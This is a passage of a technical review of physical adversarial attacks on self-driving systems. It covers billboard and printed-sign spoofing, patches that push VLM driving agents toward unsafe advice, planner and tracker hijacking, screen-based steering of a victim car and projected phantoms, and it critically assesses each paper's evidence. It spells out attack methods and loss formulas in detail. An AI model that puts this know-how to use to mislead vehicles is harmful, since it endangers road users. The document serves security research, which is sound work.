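An attacker could hijack someone else's screen. According to an article from NYU Tandon, the engineering school where Patel and his colleagues worked, pranksters once broke into a shed containing an advertising company's computers and showed pornography over a Michigan highway for 15 minutes. The team's own digital billboard and highway existed only in the simulator, though the article says the team erected the billboard beside a highway.

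A hacked screen can also mislead some cars with an ordinary picture of a road sign. TechSpot, a technology news site, reported a test in which researchers inserted a stop sign into a digital billboard's display. Showing the sign for 0.42 seconds fooled a Tesla running Autopilot, and showing it for an eighth of a second fooled a Mobileye 630, a driver-assistance device.

Printed advertisements can have a similar effect. In *bAdvertisement*, Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022) imagined an attacker who takes over a printing company's computer and hides a road sign in a customer's advertisement. Their printed advertisement made a Mobileye 630 PRO prompt the driver to slow down, although no such sign applied to the road.

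These attacks need neither the network's weights nor an optimised pattern, because the detector treats a picture of a sign as a sign. A false sign may cause braking or a warning but, unlike Patel and colleagues' screen, it doesn't let the attacker choose the car's path.

### Advertising panels and vision-language models

Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which take in camera images and produce text. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, tested patches on three such systems: Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. They built two scenes in CARLA 0.9.14.

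In the city scene, a car approaches a crosswalk at 30 km/h while a pedestrian crosses. A one-metre-square patch on a bus shelter's advertising panel is meant to make the model recommend accelerating. In the highway scene, the car travels at 85 km/h in the right lane, next to a concrete barrier. A 2-by-1-metre patch on a billboard is meant to make the model recommend turning right, into the barrier.

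The attack is black-box, so Fernandez and colleagues estimated the gradients with a method called Natural Evolution Strategies. For a current patch θ, the software draws N random noise patterns εᵢ. It tests the patch with each pattern added and with the same pattern subtracted, then combines the results:

$$g \approx \frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[J(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon_i)-J(\theta-\sigma\varepsilon_i)\big]\,\varepsilon_i, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha g$$

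J is the loss, σ sets the strength of the noise and α is the step size. If adding a noise pattern gives a lower loss than subtracting it, the update adds a little of that pattern to the patch.

The loss has to compare sentences because the three models word their answers differently. CLIP's text encoder, a separate network, turns the model's answer and the attacker's target sentence into vectors (lists of numbers). The loss is low when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. For the crosswalk, the target sentence is an instruction to the driver to accelerate because the road is clear.

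The search tests 20 noise patterns twice each in each of 150 rounds, which comes to about 6,000 queries per patch. The number may be five times higher, because Fernandez and colleagues also describe averaging the loss over five random variations of every candidate. They name only Dolphins as the model queried during the search, but elsewhere they describe a method that works across all three models, so it is unclear whether the results for the other two come from patches optimised for those models or from patches that transferred from Dolphins.

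| Model | Unsafe recommendation, crosswalk | Unsafe recommendation, highway | Both scenes | Without the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 73.1% | 79.2% | 76.0% | 3.8% |
| OmniDrive | 71.8% | 75.6% | 73.5% | 5.1% |
| LeapVAD | 68.4% | 81.7% | 75.0% | 6.3% |

All these figures are shares of frames, so they measure component-level success. Fernandez and colleagues took frames at half-second intervals and scored the recommendation for each one. They call the experiments closed-loop but report no steering, braking or crashes. On the highway, they kept collecting frames until the car had passed the patch. A car steered by the repeated recommendation to turn right would have hit the barrier before passing the patch, so the recommendations almost certainly did not control the car.

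The highway figures also fit poorly with the rest of the description. At 85 km/h, the car travels nearly 12 metres between sampled frames. Fernandez and colleagues say that the attack failed at distances beyond about 30 metres and below 5, so each approach should yield only two or three successful frames. Yet they report success in more than three-quarters of the highway frames, with average runs of 6.9 to 7.8 successful frames in a row. The car may have moved more slowly than stated, or the frames may have been closer together. Until someone explains the difference, there is only weak evidence that the attack lasts long enough to defeat checks across several frames.

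Another reason for caution is that these models may receive little of the pattern's detail. Dolphins processes images of 336 by 336 pixels. If the whole camera frame is shrunk to that size and the lens has a 90-degree field of view, the one-metre patch is about 17 pixels wide from 10 metres away. The patch may still work at that size, but the published results compare it only with the scene without a patch. A random pattern on the same panel would have been a valuable control.

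The patch also changed how the models described the scene. Dolphins mentioned the pedestrian in 92.3% of frames without the patch and 21.2% with it. With the patch, LeapVAD still mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of frames but recommended accelerating in 68.4%, so it must have done both in at least 16.6%. This estimate depends on a keyword search, which would also count a statement that no pedestrian was present. If it is roughly right, checking that the model has noticed the pedestrian would miss some of the dangerous advice.

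### Patches on vehicles in NAVSIM

*Off the Rails* tests patches against planners that produce a path instead of written advice. The software pastes the patch over the nearest suitable vehicle, 5 to 10 metres away by default, rather than on a billboard. The patch is half as wide and half as high as the vehicle's outline. At that size and distance, it takes up far more of the image than most billboards do.

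The four planners, DiffusionDrive and three versions of GTRS, each start with a fixed set of possible paths, from 20 in DiffusionDrive to 16,384 in the largest version of GTRS. A network scores the paths using the camera images, and the planner returns the one with the highest score. If a safe path scores 2.0 and a dangerous one 1.9, a small change in the image may reverse their order.

Picking the highest score is an abrupt choice that provides no useful gradient. The white-box attack therefore optimises the patch on a weighted average of all the paths:

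$$\hat{\tau} = \sum_{v} w_v\,\tau^{(v)}, \qquad w_v = \frac{e^{\beta \ell_v}}{\sum_u e^{\beta \ell_u}}$$

Here τ⁽ᵛ⁾ is path v and ℓᵥ is its score. A larger β gives more weight to the highest-scoring paths. The attack's objective rewards fast forward movement, drifting to the side and sudden braking. In the final test, the planner chooses a single path as it normally does.

NAVSIM tests a planner's path without rendering new images. The planner receives camera images from one moment of a recorded drive and returns a path for the next few seconds. A controller then follows the path in a simple model of the car's movement, and NAVSIM checks the result against a map and the recorded positions of other road users. The test is open-loop for the planner, because it never receives an image from the car's new position and can't correct its path. The controller can still correct small errors in following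 the path. The supplement to *Off the Rails* nonetheless calls this closed-loop evaluation.

NAVSIM combines several measures into one score:

$$\text{score} = C \times D \times (\text{weighted sum of progress, time to collision, comfort and direction})$$

C is zero if the car causes a collision, and D is zero if it leaves the drivable area. Otherwise, both are one. *Off the Rails* counts an attack as successful if the patch lowers the score by any amount, so a patch that makes the ride slightly less comfortable can count as a success even if it creates no danger.

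On a single recorded drive, the optimised patches had a success rate of 100% against all four planners. A random texture also had 100% against two of them, although the discussion of the results mentions only GTRS-Aug. The random texture lowered that planner's score by 0.01% and caused no extra collisions. Every success rate for this drive is either 0% or 100%, which suggests that the whole drive counted as one trial. The collision rates are multiples of one-twelfth, so the drive probably contained 12 scenes. The largest increase for a planner that already caused two collisions was from 16.7% to 33.3%, which would mean two more collisions.

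The results over many drives are more informative:

| Planner | Success rate: random texture / optimised patch | Collision rate: no patch / random texture / optimised patch |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 45% / 69% | 1.3% / 2.2% / 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 55% / 61% | 9.3% / 9.2% / 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 48% / 51% | 2.6% / 2.6% / 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 42% / 52% | 0.7% / 0.7% / 2.9% |

The random texture "succeeds" on about half of the drives, as we would expect if it raised the score about as often as it lowered it. The optimised patch's 51% success rate against GTRS-Aug is therefore very weak evidence by itself. The collision rates are better evidence. They barely changed with the random texture, but the optimised patch raised them considerably for DiffusionDrive and GTRS-Aug, so the optimisation mattered for those two. The effect on GTRS-DP was small.

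Even these collision rates may overstate how often a patch left on a vehicle would cause collisions in ordinary traffic. According to the supplement, the researchers optimised a patch on the scenes from each drive and then tested it on the same scenes. A real patch would have to work in scenes the attacker had never recorded.

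## Why does fooling one network often fail to change what the car does?

A patch can change a network's output in most frames and still leave the car's path almost unchanged. Other parts of the driving agent filter that output, average it over time, compare it with a map or route, and sometimes discard it. The error caused by the patch has to be large enough and last long enough to get past all of them.

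The attack may also be weak from the start. In *Off the Rails*, the collision rate was 38.4% when the attack could alter the pixels of each frame separately, but 13.6% when it had to use the same patch in every frame.

### Where an error can disappear

Suppose a patch makes a detector miss a stop sign. In a modular stack, the detector passes each frame's detections to a tracker, which predicts where every known object should appear next and matches those predictions to the new detections. The tracker usually uses a Kalman filter, which combines an object's estimated position and speed with each new measurement.

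Detectors make occasional mistakes even without an attack, so the tracker doesn't rely on any single frame. It starts a track only after the detector finds an object in H successive frames, and deletes the track only after R successive frames without a match. Autoware, one of the open-source stacks, has used H = 3 and R = 5, while one research tracker uses 4 and 40. At 20 frames a second, the research tracker can keep a sign's track for two seconds after the detector last found the sign.

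*ControlLoc*, by Ma, Wang and colleagues, cites an estimate that an attack on the detector alone must succeed in at least 98% of 60 consecutive frames to have much effect on tracking. Even that may not be enough against a tracker that drops an object only after 60 consecutive misses (R = 60). If each frame had an independent 98% chance of a miss, the chance of missing all 60 would be only about 30%.

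The planner works from the tracks, so the car's response depends on whether a track exists when the car reaches its braking distance. Misses after that come too late to help the attacker. Some cars don't need to detect the sign, because their high-definition maps already list it. DiPalma, Wang and colleagues gave this as a reason in *Demo* (2021) to attack the detection of a truck instead of a sign.

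Later steps in a driving agent can correct or weaken a false steering direction. When a CARLA agent's network predicts waypoints, the software uses them to compute an aim angle, the direction in which the car should head. The GPS rule in NEAT and TCP replaces this angle only if it is far from the direction of the next target, so large errors are more likely to be corrected than small ones. The PID controller then computes a steering command from the angles in recent frames as well as the current one, which weakens the effect of a brief error.

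### Stopping and steering three CARLA agents

Wong and colleagues tested how much these later stages matter by attacking three agents from the CARLA Leaderboard without changing their code, weights or settings. TCP predicts both waypoints and direct controls, NEAT predicts waypoints, and Rails predicts direct controls. All three rely on cameras and do not use LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses.

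The tests took place at two locations in CARLA's Town 2, a straight road and a right turn. Every agent completed both routes without an infraction when there was no patch. On the straight road, the attacker wanted the car to stop or to steer into the opposite lane. At the right turn, the goal was to make the car miss the turn.

For a network that predicts waypoints (xᵢ, yᵢ), measured from the car's own position, the two attack losses are

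$$A_{\text{stop}} = \sum_i \lVert (x_i, y_i) \rVert^2, \qquad A_{\text{steer}} = 0.1\,(V - v^*)^2 + \frac{50}{n}\sum_i (S_i - s^*)^2$$

The stopping loss is small when all the waypoints lie close to the car, which is a signal for the controller to hardly move it. In the steering loss, V is the speed implied by the waypoints, Sᵢ is the direction of waypoint i, and v* and s* are the attacker's targets. Stopping the car required one patch, while steering it required two larger ones. For steering, the software also revealed the recorded route gradually during optimisation, because the patch had to work in the early frames, when the car should begin to leave its normal path.

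The stopping attack worked against all three agents. The most detailed results are for TCP, which drove the road with no patch, with a patch of random noise, with a patch optimised without corrections for CARLA's lighting, and with the fully optimised patch. Only the fully optimised patch stopped the car, and three repetitions gave the same result. The noise control shows that TCP doesn't stop for just any bright square on the road.

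All the steering patches failed at first. On the straight road, the patch turned TCP's aim angle to the left, but the steering command did not follow. At the turn, the patch weakened the right-hand aim angle for about 30 frames, and the GPS rule corrected the command. Wong and colleagues then bypassed the network and forced a constant left aim angle on the agent, but the car still stayed in its lane.

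When they switched off TCP's rules, the same patches caused lane infractions. This is strong evidence that the rules had stopped the attack, since the patches and the network were unchanged. They also analysed the routes in Town 2 and found that the GPS rules alone make a steering attack on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations. An attack could still fail in the remaining locations, because the patch would have to mislead the network and get past the controller.

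At the turn, the patch used against NEAT also weakened the predicted right turn, but the car kept turning right even with the rules switched off. Wong and colleagues think the PID controller was probably responsible. But when they forced a constant aim angle with the rules off, the controller followed it and the car left its lane. The controller can therefore follow a false direction if it is strong and lasting. The most likely explanation is that the patch's effect on NEAT was too small or too brief to change the car's path, although nobody has tested this directly. One test would be to record the aim angles the patch produces and feed them to the controller at increasing strength.

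Stopping may be easier because nothing in the agents seems to conflict with it. The GPS rule compares directions, so a stationary car pointing the right way satisfies it. Slowing down also keeps the patch in view for longer, whereas starting to swerve changes the view the attack depends on.

Wong and colleagues did not test steering attacks on Rails, which lacks GPS input and might have been an easier target. They do not report how many times they repeated the steering tests. Their patches were unlit, which makes the stopping successes less convincing than the steering failures. Their attacker knew nothing about the rules. An attacker who knew them could choose a location where the rule is inactive, or add a loss term that keeps the false angle just below the rule's threshold.

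The rules can also cause driving errors without any attack, as GPS-based rules did in earlier work that Wong and colleagues cite. OpenPilot, which the dirty-road patches defeated, only keeps the car in its lane and has no planned route to check the network's path against.

### A screen that keeps steering TCP

A more recent attack steered TCP much more successfully. In *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker's car drives about 12 metres ahead of the victim with a screen on its back. The aim is to lead the victim to another destination without a crash.

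Before the drive, the attacker optimises patches for five steering directions, from 18 degrees left to 18 degrees right. A second optimisation works against each patch by changing the background and the GPS and other signals within set limits, so that the patch has to work in difficult conditions. During the drive, a rear camera measures the victim's sideways offset l from the attacker's route and its heading error Δθ. The software computes a correction

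$$\Delta\phi = -k_l\, l - k_\theta\, \Delta\theta$$

and displays the patch closest to it. The constants k set how strongly the correction responds to each error. If the victim starts to return to its own route, the screen shows a patch that pushes it back.

Sun and colleagues tested 39 alternative routes in CARLA 0.9.15. TCP reached the attacker's destination on 34 of them: 13 of 13 routes with one intersection, 11 of 13 with two, and 10 of 13 with three. SimLingo, an agent built on a vision-language model, also reached it on 34.

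Several differences from Wong and colleagues' tests could explain this. Their patches lay on the road and were in view only briefly, while a screen on the car ahead stays in view and can correct for failed attempts. Most of the diversions also happened at intersections, where more than one direction leads to a drivable road. However, Sun and colleagues do not discuss TCP's GPS override, so it is unclear whether the patches got past the override or it was inactive in the version they used.

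The experiment also has no drive in which the same car leads with a blank screen or random pattern, so some of the diversion may come from the victim following the vehicle ahead. After a change of patch, the steering moved in the intended direction 73% of the time for SimLingo and about 78% for TCP. A patch with no effect might score around 50%, so the screen probably influences the steering, but it's unclear from these figures how much of the success depends on it.

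### Printed stop signs in a simulated drive

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* tested whether published stop-sign attacks make a car with a modular driving stack run the sign. It covered three attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) and four object detectors (three generations of YOLO, and Faster R-CNN). None of the attacks had public code, so the researchers rebuilt RP2 and FTE, and for SIB they used sign images from its designers. The rebuilt RP2 fooled the detector in 61.0% of frames under the original conditions, close to the published 63.5%.

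They combined a physical measurement with a simulated drive:

1. They printed each pattern on several sheets, joined them into a full-size sign, and put it beside a road on a sunny day.
2. They filmed it with a phone from 45 metres down to 4, along the line a car would drive, and divided the distance into nine bands.
3. They ran the detector on at least 400 frames per band and recorded how often it found the sign.
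4. In the SVL simulator, they took the true position of the stop sign and deleted it from individual frames at random, at the measured rate for that distance.
5. The remaining detections went through a tracker, a planner from Apollo, and controllers that drove the simulated car.

*SoK* had used published detection rates in a similar way, but here the rates came from the researchers' own printed signs. These rates reflect real ink, daylight and a real lens, while the simulator supplies the car's reaction. The method can't capture anything the nine averages leave out, such as the order in which the misses happen.

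The researchers ran ten drives at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, starting from different positions. They report that no attack caused a violation, although component-level success peaked at 71.2%, with RP2 against YOLO v2.

The detection rates by distance help explain why:

| Distance | YOLO v2, clean sign | YOLO v2, RP2 sign | YOLO v5, clean sign | YOLO v5, FTE sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% | 100% | 91.2% |
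| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% | 100% | 99.7% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% | 98.7% | 88.2% |
| 25–30 m | 0% | 0% | 89.4% | 48.4% |
| 30–35 m | 0% | 0% | 52.3% | 3.9% |
| 35–40 m | 0% | 0% | 25.3% | 0% |
| 40–45 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The FTE pattern hid the sign well from YOLO v5 at distances over 30 metres, but hardly at all within 20 metres. A car at 35 mph needs about 20 metres to stop under hard braking. Since the detector found the sign in 88% of frames between 20 and 25 metres, the car was usually tracking it in time to stop.

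The 71.2% for YOLO v2 is misleading because it is the plain average of the miss rates in nine distance bands, and in the five bands beyond 20 metres the detector never found even a clean sign. By the same calculation, a clean sign would score 66.4%. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLO v2 found the patched sign slightly more often than the clean one. We can therefore learn little about the rest of the driving system from the failed attack on this detector, because the patch barely changed the detections that mattered. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites the gap between more than 70% misdetection and no effect on driving as a central motivation for its tests. The YOLO v5 result supports that argument better, since FTE scored 41.0% there and a clean sign would score 26.0%.

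The results for YOLO v2 at higher speeds are also hard to interpret. The researchers' first table gives zero violations at all three speeds, with and without the pattern. A later comparison leaves out 30 and 35 mph for YOLO v2 because it includes only speeds at which the car reliably stops for a clean sign. At 35 mph, a car that first detects the sign at 20 metres would have no margin for starting a track. The safest reading is that only the 25 mph test of this detector is valid.

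### Seven frames before the braking point

SIB, for example, does reduce detection by YOLO v3 in the critical band. At 30 mph, the car travels 13.4 metres a second, so a camera taking 20 frames a second captures one every 0.67 metres, or about seven between 20 and 15 metres from the sign. The braking distance at this speed is about 15 metres.

The researchers found that YOLO v3 detected the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames in that band, compared with 100% for a clean sign. The chance of a miss in one frame is 0.096. If the frames are independent, the chance of missing all seven is

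$$0.096^7 \approx 7.5 \times 10^{-8}$$

or about one in 13 million. So if the car needed only one detection in this band to stop, the attack would almost never work.

But neighbouring frames are rarely independent. They show nearly the same sign, from nearly the same angle and in the same light, so a miss in one makes a miss in the next more likely. Let m be the overall miss rate and q the chance that another miss follows a miss. The chance of seven misses in a row is then

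$$P = m\,q^6$$

With m = 0.096 and q = 0.5, this is 0.15%. With q = 0.9, it is 5.1%, or about one approach in 20. The measured average of 9.6% is compatible with any of these values, because it could come from isolated misses scattered over every approach or from a few approaches on which glare hid the sign throughout.

The simulation could not reproduce this difference because it deleted the sign from each frame separately at random. Replaying whole sequences of hits and misses from the videos would have preserved the long runs. This seems feasible, since the researchers had hundreds of frames for each band. However, a run of misses in the videos might be longer or shorter than one at driving speed.

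The tracker can also help the attack, because it starts a track only after H detections in a row. With H = 4 and independent frames, the chance of four successive detections somewhere among the seven frames is 86%, so the car would lack a track at 15 metres in about one approach in seven. Including detections from the previous band, where YOLO v3 still found the sign in 38.2% of frames, reduces this to about one in ten. The attack might therefore sometimes succeed against a cautious tracker, even with independent frames.

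### How much ten runs can show

A true violation rate of 10% per drive would be easy to miss in ten drives, because they would produce no violations 35% of the time.

The usual way to express this is an upper bound. When n independent runs contain no violation, the highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For n = 10, this gives about 26%. The result is therefore good evidence that the patches usually fail, but weak evidence that they always fail. Pooling the 30 drives across all three speeds lowers the bound to about 9.5%, but this assumes that the risk is the same at every speed, which is unlikely because braking distance increases with speed.

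The same caution applies to successes. The car stopped in all three of Wong and colleagues' runs, which is compatible with a true stopping rate as low as 37%. The patch position and the light were also the same each time, so the repetitions mainly show that the simulator gives consistent results. Runs with different roads, traffic or starting positions would reveal more.

The result also depends on the tracker and braking settings. The researchers tried FTE against YOLO v5 at 35 mph with three trackers and two braking strengths. With hard braking of 6 metres per second squared, the original pattern never caused a violation. With gentler braking of 3.4 metres per second squared, it caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. The finding that earlier attacks have no effect on driving therefore holds only for a car that brakes hard when necessary.

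The pattern may not have caused some of those violations. A car braking at 3.4 metres per second squared from 35 mph needs 36 metres to stop, and YOLO v5 detected even a clean sign in only 25.3% of frames between 35 and 40 metres. The published comparison includes no drives with a clean sign at this setting, so we can't tell how often the car would have run one.

### SysAdv

The researchers argue that earlier attacks failed because their designers optimised the patterns for the wrong views. The researchers' own method, SysAdv, changes Expectation over Transformation in two ways and can be combined with existing attacks.

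One change concerns how often the optimisation uses each apparent size of the sign. Earlier methods picked the sign's width in pixels uniformly from a range. A moving car doesn't see the sizes equally often. A sign of width L at distance D appears s = fL/D pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. If the car starts at distance D₀ and drives at a constant speed v with a camera taking η frames a second, the number of frames F captured by the time the sign reaches width s is

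$$F(s) = \frac{\eta}{v}\left(D_0 - \frac{fL}{s}\right), \qquad \frac{dF}{ds} = \frac{\eta f L}{v s^2}$$

On a steady approach, the sign grows slowly in the image while it is far away and quickly when it is near, so the frequency of each size s is proportional to 1/s². For widths from 30 to 416 pixels, uniform sampling would draw 82% of its samples from signs wider than 100 pixels, although the sign is that large in only about 25% of frames. SysAdv instead samples sizes in proportion to 1/s².

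The other change limits the range of distances. The lower limit is the braking distance, because a car that first detects the sign closer than that cannot stop in time. The upper limit is the distance at which the detector starts to find a clean sign, because beyond it the detector misses the sign anyway. The pattern can then be tuned to the frames that determine whether the car stops.

In a pure simulation test of RP2, patterns optimised for sign widths of 30 to 100 pixels hid the sign in 70.5% of frames on average, compared with 51.9% for those optimised for 30 to 416 pixels. The wide-range pattern succeeded 98.6% of the time between 4 and 5 metres, when the car could no longer stop, but almost never between 10 and 20 metres.

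The researchers printed the new patterns, measured detection rates again, and repeated the simulated drives. The following table shows the share of ten runs that ended in a violation:

| Attack, detector and speed | Original | Sizes corrected | Range corrected | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2, 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3, 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLO v3, 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
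| FTE, YOLO v5, 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLO v5, 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLO v5, 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

Correcting both the sizes and the range raises the average from zero to about 72%, much more than correcting the sizes alone (20%) or the range alone (about 28%).

Higher speed helps the attacker because the car has to detect the sign from further away, where the pattern works best. At 25 mph, the car can detect the sign as late as about 10 metres away, a distance at which both versions of FTE work poorly. YOLO v5 had one violation in ten runs at this speed, and only with an extra penalty on sharp colour changes. That is too few to distinguish from the original pattern's zero.

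The gains are too large to be mostly chance, but the drives still used random, independent deletions. If long runs of misses are common on real roads, the original patterns may be more dangerous than they appear in the table, while long runs of detections could make the new patterns less reliable. The researchers say the effect on real driving systems remains unclear.

Stop signs may also be an especially hard target. The researchers applied the same procedure to an adversarial T-shirt that hides a pedestrian. The original shirt led to a collision in 47% of runs on average, and SysAdv raised this to 82%. At 35 mph with YOLO v2, the original shirt caused a collision in all ten runs. This is evidence that attacks designed for a detector alone can affect driving, although the researchers report no collision rate for an ordinary shirt.

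### The patch on the truck

Many newer attacks are still evaluated by their effect on the detector. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, put patches on trucks in CARLA, captured images from several viewpoints and ran object detectors on them. The patches are meant to work on detectors the attacker has never seen, and in tests on ordinary photographs they reduced detection much more than random noise did. But the CARLA test didn't include a driving agent, so it can't show whether a car would hit the truck.

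In 2021, DiPalma and colleagues optimised a patch for the back of a box truck to lower the detector's confidence over many frames, with random changes in perspective, size and cropping. They then let Apollo drive towards the truck in the LGSVL simulator, using cameras for perception. The car detected the truck and stopped when the patch was harmless, but with the adversarial patch it failed to detect the truck and drove into it.

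The harmless patch is a good control because it shows that covering the back of the truck was not enough to hide it. Maps also don't include trucks, so the planner has no stored information to use instead. The one-page description gives no success rates, speeds or number of runs, so it establishes only that a rendered patch caused a crash through the whole stack at least once.

### Turning the tracker against the car

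ControlLoc, which Ma and colleagues presented in 2025, exploits the tracker's memory. Its patches mislead the detector for only a few frames but leave the tracker with a wrong estimate of where an object is going.

Suppose a car is parked in the victim's lane with a screen on its back. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. The detector and tracker first locate the parked car correctly.
2. The screen shows a patch that makes the detector lose the car's true outline and report a similar one slightly to the side.
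3. The false outline still overlaps the old one enough for the tracker to match them, so the tracker concludes that the car is moving sideways.
4. The patch hides the car for a few more frames, and the tracker keeps moving its predicted position to the side.
5. When the detector finds the car again, its true position no longer matches the track. The false track can survive for up to R frames, and the tracker needs H new detections before it accepts the car in its real place.

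Ma and colleagues call this a move-out attack, because an obstacle seems to leave the lane and the victim may drive into it. In a move-in attack, a car parked at the roadside seems to enter the lane, and the victim brakes for no reason. They found that 87% of the top 15 trackers with public code on a standard benchmark share the design that makes these attacks possible.

The false outline has to be as far from the true one as the matching rule allows, because the tracker estimates almost no sideways speed if the outline moves too little and treats it as a new object if it moves too far. The optimisation has to control the outline's position, shape and confidence together. An earlier method that added these goals into one loss worked poorly. Ma and colleagues instead switch between two losses. The first hides the true outline and makes the false one appear, then the second adjusts the false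 outline's position and shape.

On recorded drives, the attack took over the track in 98.1% of cases and needed 2.8 frames on average. For a physical test, Ma and colleagues inserted four adversarial frames into an ordinary advertisement on a 32-inch monitor behind a real car. They filmed it from four sideways positions, against six backgrounds and in three kinds of light, taking five videos of each combination. Apollo's detector and tracker lost the correct track in 79% of the videos, compared with none for the earlier method. The success rate was 87% on a cloudy day, 77% in sun and 73% at night.

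They measured how far and how fast the false track moved in those videos, then injected that movement into Apollo in LGSVL. As in the stop-sign study, the simulator did not have to render the pattern. Apollo behaved normally without an attack. In the detailed results, attacks made it collide in 72.1% of move-out runs and make unnecessary emergency stops in 82.9% of move-in runs. The paper's summary gives 72.5% and 96.3%, and the paper does not explain the large difference for emergency stops.

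Even the lower figures may overstate how often the full attack succeeds. If every simulated run began with a track already under the attacker's control, those figures have to be multiplied by the chance of gaining that control. For the move-out attack, the physical success rate was 70.5%, so the combined rate would be about 51%. The description doesn't make clear whether the injected movement already accounts for failed attempts.

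Speed affects the two attacks differently. A slow car may still be some distance from the obstacle when the false track expires, so move-out attacks work less well at low speed. In a move-in attack, a fast car may pass the parked vehicle before that vehicle's false track reaches the lane.

Another sensor can also correct the error. When Apollo combined cameras with LiDAR but relied mainly on the camera, the attack still worked in 76.8% of runs. When it relied mainly on LiDAR, the system often corrected the false position. Ma and colleagues also suggest stricter handling of tracks that no longer match a detection. Deleting these tracks sooner would shorten the effect of ControlLoc, but it would make the car lose track of a stop sign after a few missed frames, which would help simpler attacks that tracking now prevents from working.

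## Can projected light be simulated as an attack?

An attacker can use a projector to change a road scene without touching it, then switch the projector off once the car has passed. The attacker can project a phantom, which is a recognisable picture of something that isn't there, such as a speed limit sign, a pedestrian or a lane line. Like showing false signs on hacked billboards, this requires no knowledge of the network. The attacker can also project an optimised pattern onto a real object, such as a stop sign, so that a detector no longer recognises it. This pattern is an adversarial patch made of light, and designing it requires the gradients of the target network or a similar one.

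A game engine can represent both uses fairly well because the physics is simple. But nobody appears to have published a closed-loop simulation of either, so nearly all the evidence comes from tests with real projectors, mostly in dim light.

### Projectors add light but cannot remove it

For a matte surface under a projector, the light L that leaves each point is

$$L = a(E + P), \qquad P \ge 0$$

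P is the light from the projector. As with a printed poster, a is the share of light that the surface reflects and E is the ambient light. Someone who projects a pattern can choose only P, which cannot be negative, and not a, which a printed pattern would change. The black parts of a projected picture get little or no extra light.

Manufacturers rate projectors in lumens, which measure total light. Lux measures the light falling on a surface, in lumens per square metre. A projector that spreads 3,000 lumens over 3 square metres therefore adds 1,000 lux. The contrast between the lit and unlit parts of the same surface is 1 + P/E, whatever the surface reflects:

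| Scene | Ambient light | Contrast with 1,000 lux added |
|---|---|---|
| Day with thin cloud | 10,000 lux | 1.1 |
| Day with heavy cloud | 1,000 lux | 2 |
| Sunset, clear sky | 400 lux | 3.5 |
| Sunset, overcast | 40 lux | 26 |
| Lit street at night | 10 lux | 101 |

The sunset values come from *SLAP*, in which Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) projected patterns onto stop signs. The other values are round numbers, and real streets and skies vary a lot. The projector adds a tenth of the existing light under thin cloud and a hundred times the existing light on the street at night.

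A printed pattern whose dark parts reflect 10% of the light and whose light parts reflect 90% has a contrast ratio of nine at any level of ambient light. The projector in the example reaches that ratio only when the ambient light is below 125 lux.

The surface's own colour also limits what an attacker can do with projected light. Suppose the red part of a stop sign reflects 60% of red light and 5% of green and blue. Under white ambient light of strength 100 in each channel, it reflects 60 red, 5 green and 5 blue. Adding a blue beam ten times as strong as the ambient blue raises the reflected blue to 55, which makes the sign purple rather than blue. If the ambient light is ten times stronger, the same beam leaves the sign plainly red, at 600 red, 50 green and 100 blue.

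Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, describe the whole path from the projector to the camera image with one formula:

$$g = V\,M(f) + b$$

For each pixel, f is the colour sent to the projector and M is the projector's response to that signal. V is a 3 by 3 matrix describing how the surface and camera mix colours, b is the background light, and g is the colour in the camera image. The formula resembles the one Yang and colleagues used for painted rectangles, but daylight affects it differently. Stronger sunlight only raises b in the projector formula, whereas it brightens light paint more than dark paint and so increases the difference between them.

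A camera shortens its exposure in brighter ambient light, so it captures less of the projector's light. In tests by Lovisotto and colleagues, the exposure fell from 33 milliseconds at 120 lux to 9 milliseconds at 600 lux, which cut the projector light captured in each frame to about a quarter.

A projector cannot darken a surface, but an attacker can partly get around this by lighting the whole object evenly and then dimming parts of the projected image. Gnanasambandam and colleagues did this outdoors with a 3,600-lumen projector and a metal stop sign, which a classifier then labelled as a speed limit of 30. In one of their examples, neither uniform light nor a standard digital attack changed the classification, but a version corrected for the projector and surface did. An optimised pattern therefore depends on modelling the light accurately.

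They also found that strongly coloured or shiny objects, such as a bright red shirt or an apple, resist the attack, while rough surfaces and fabrics are easier to attack. Lovisotto and colleagues, however, call traffic signs an easy target because they reflect so much light. Both can be right if scattered reflection helps the attacker and mirror-like reflection doesn't, but a simulator would have to distinguish between the two kinds of reflection.

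### Phantoms and real driver-assistance systems

Phantoms depend less on accurate colour. In *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) projected speed limit signs in front of a Renault fitted with a Mobileye 630 PRO, a device that warns the driver but doesn't control the car. They put a projector about 2.5 metres from a white screen and drove towards the screen at about 25 km/h.

The device accepted signs in the wrong colours, even black and white ones, but rejected all seven wrong shapes. It needed a picture at least 16 centimetres across, and recognised the signs from roughly 5 to 16 metres away. A projection lasting a tenth of a second was enough. The device also read some impossible speed limits as real ones, such as 88 as 80 and 71 as 70, though it ignored most of the others.

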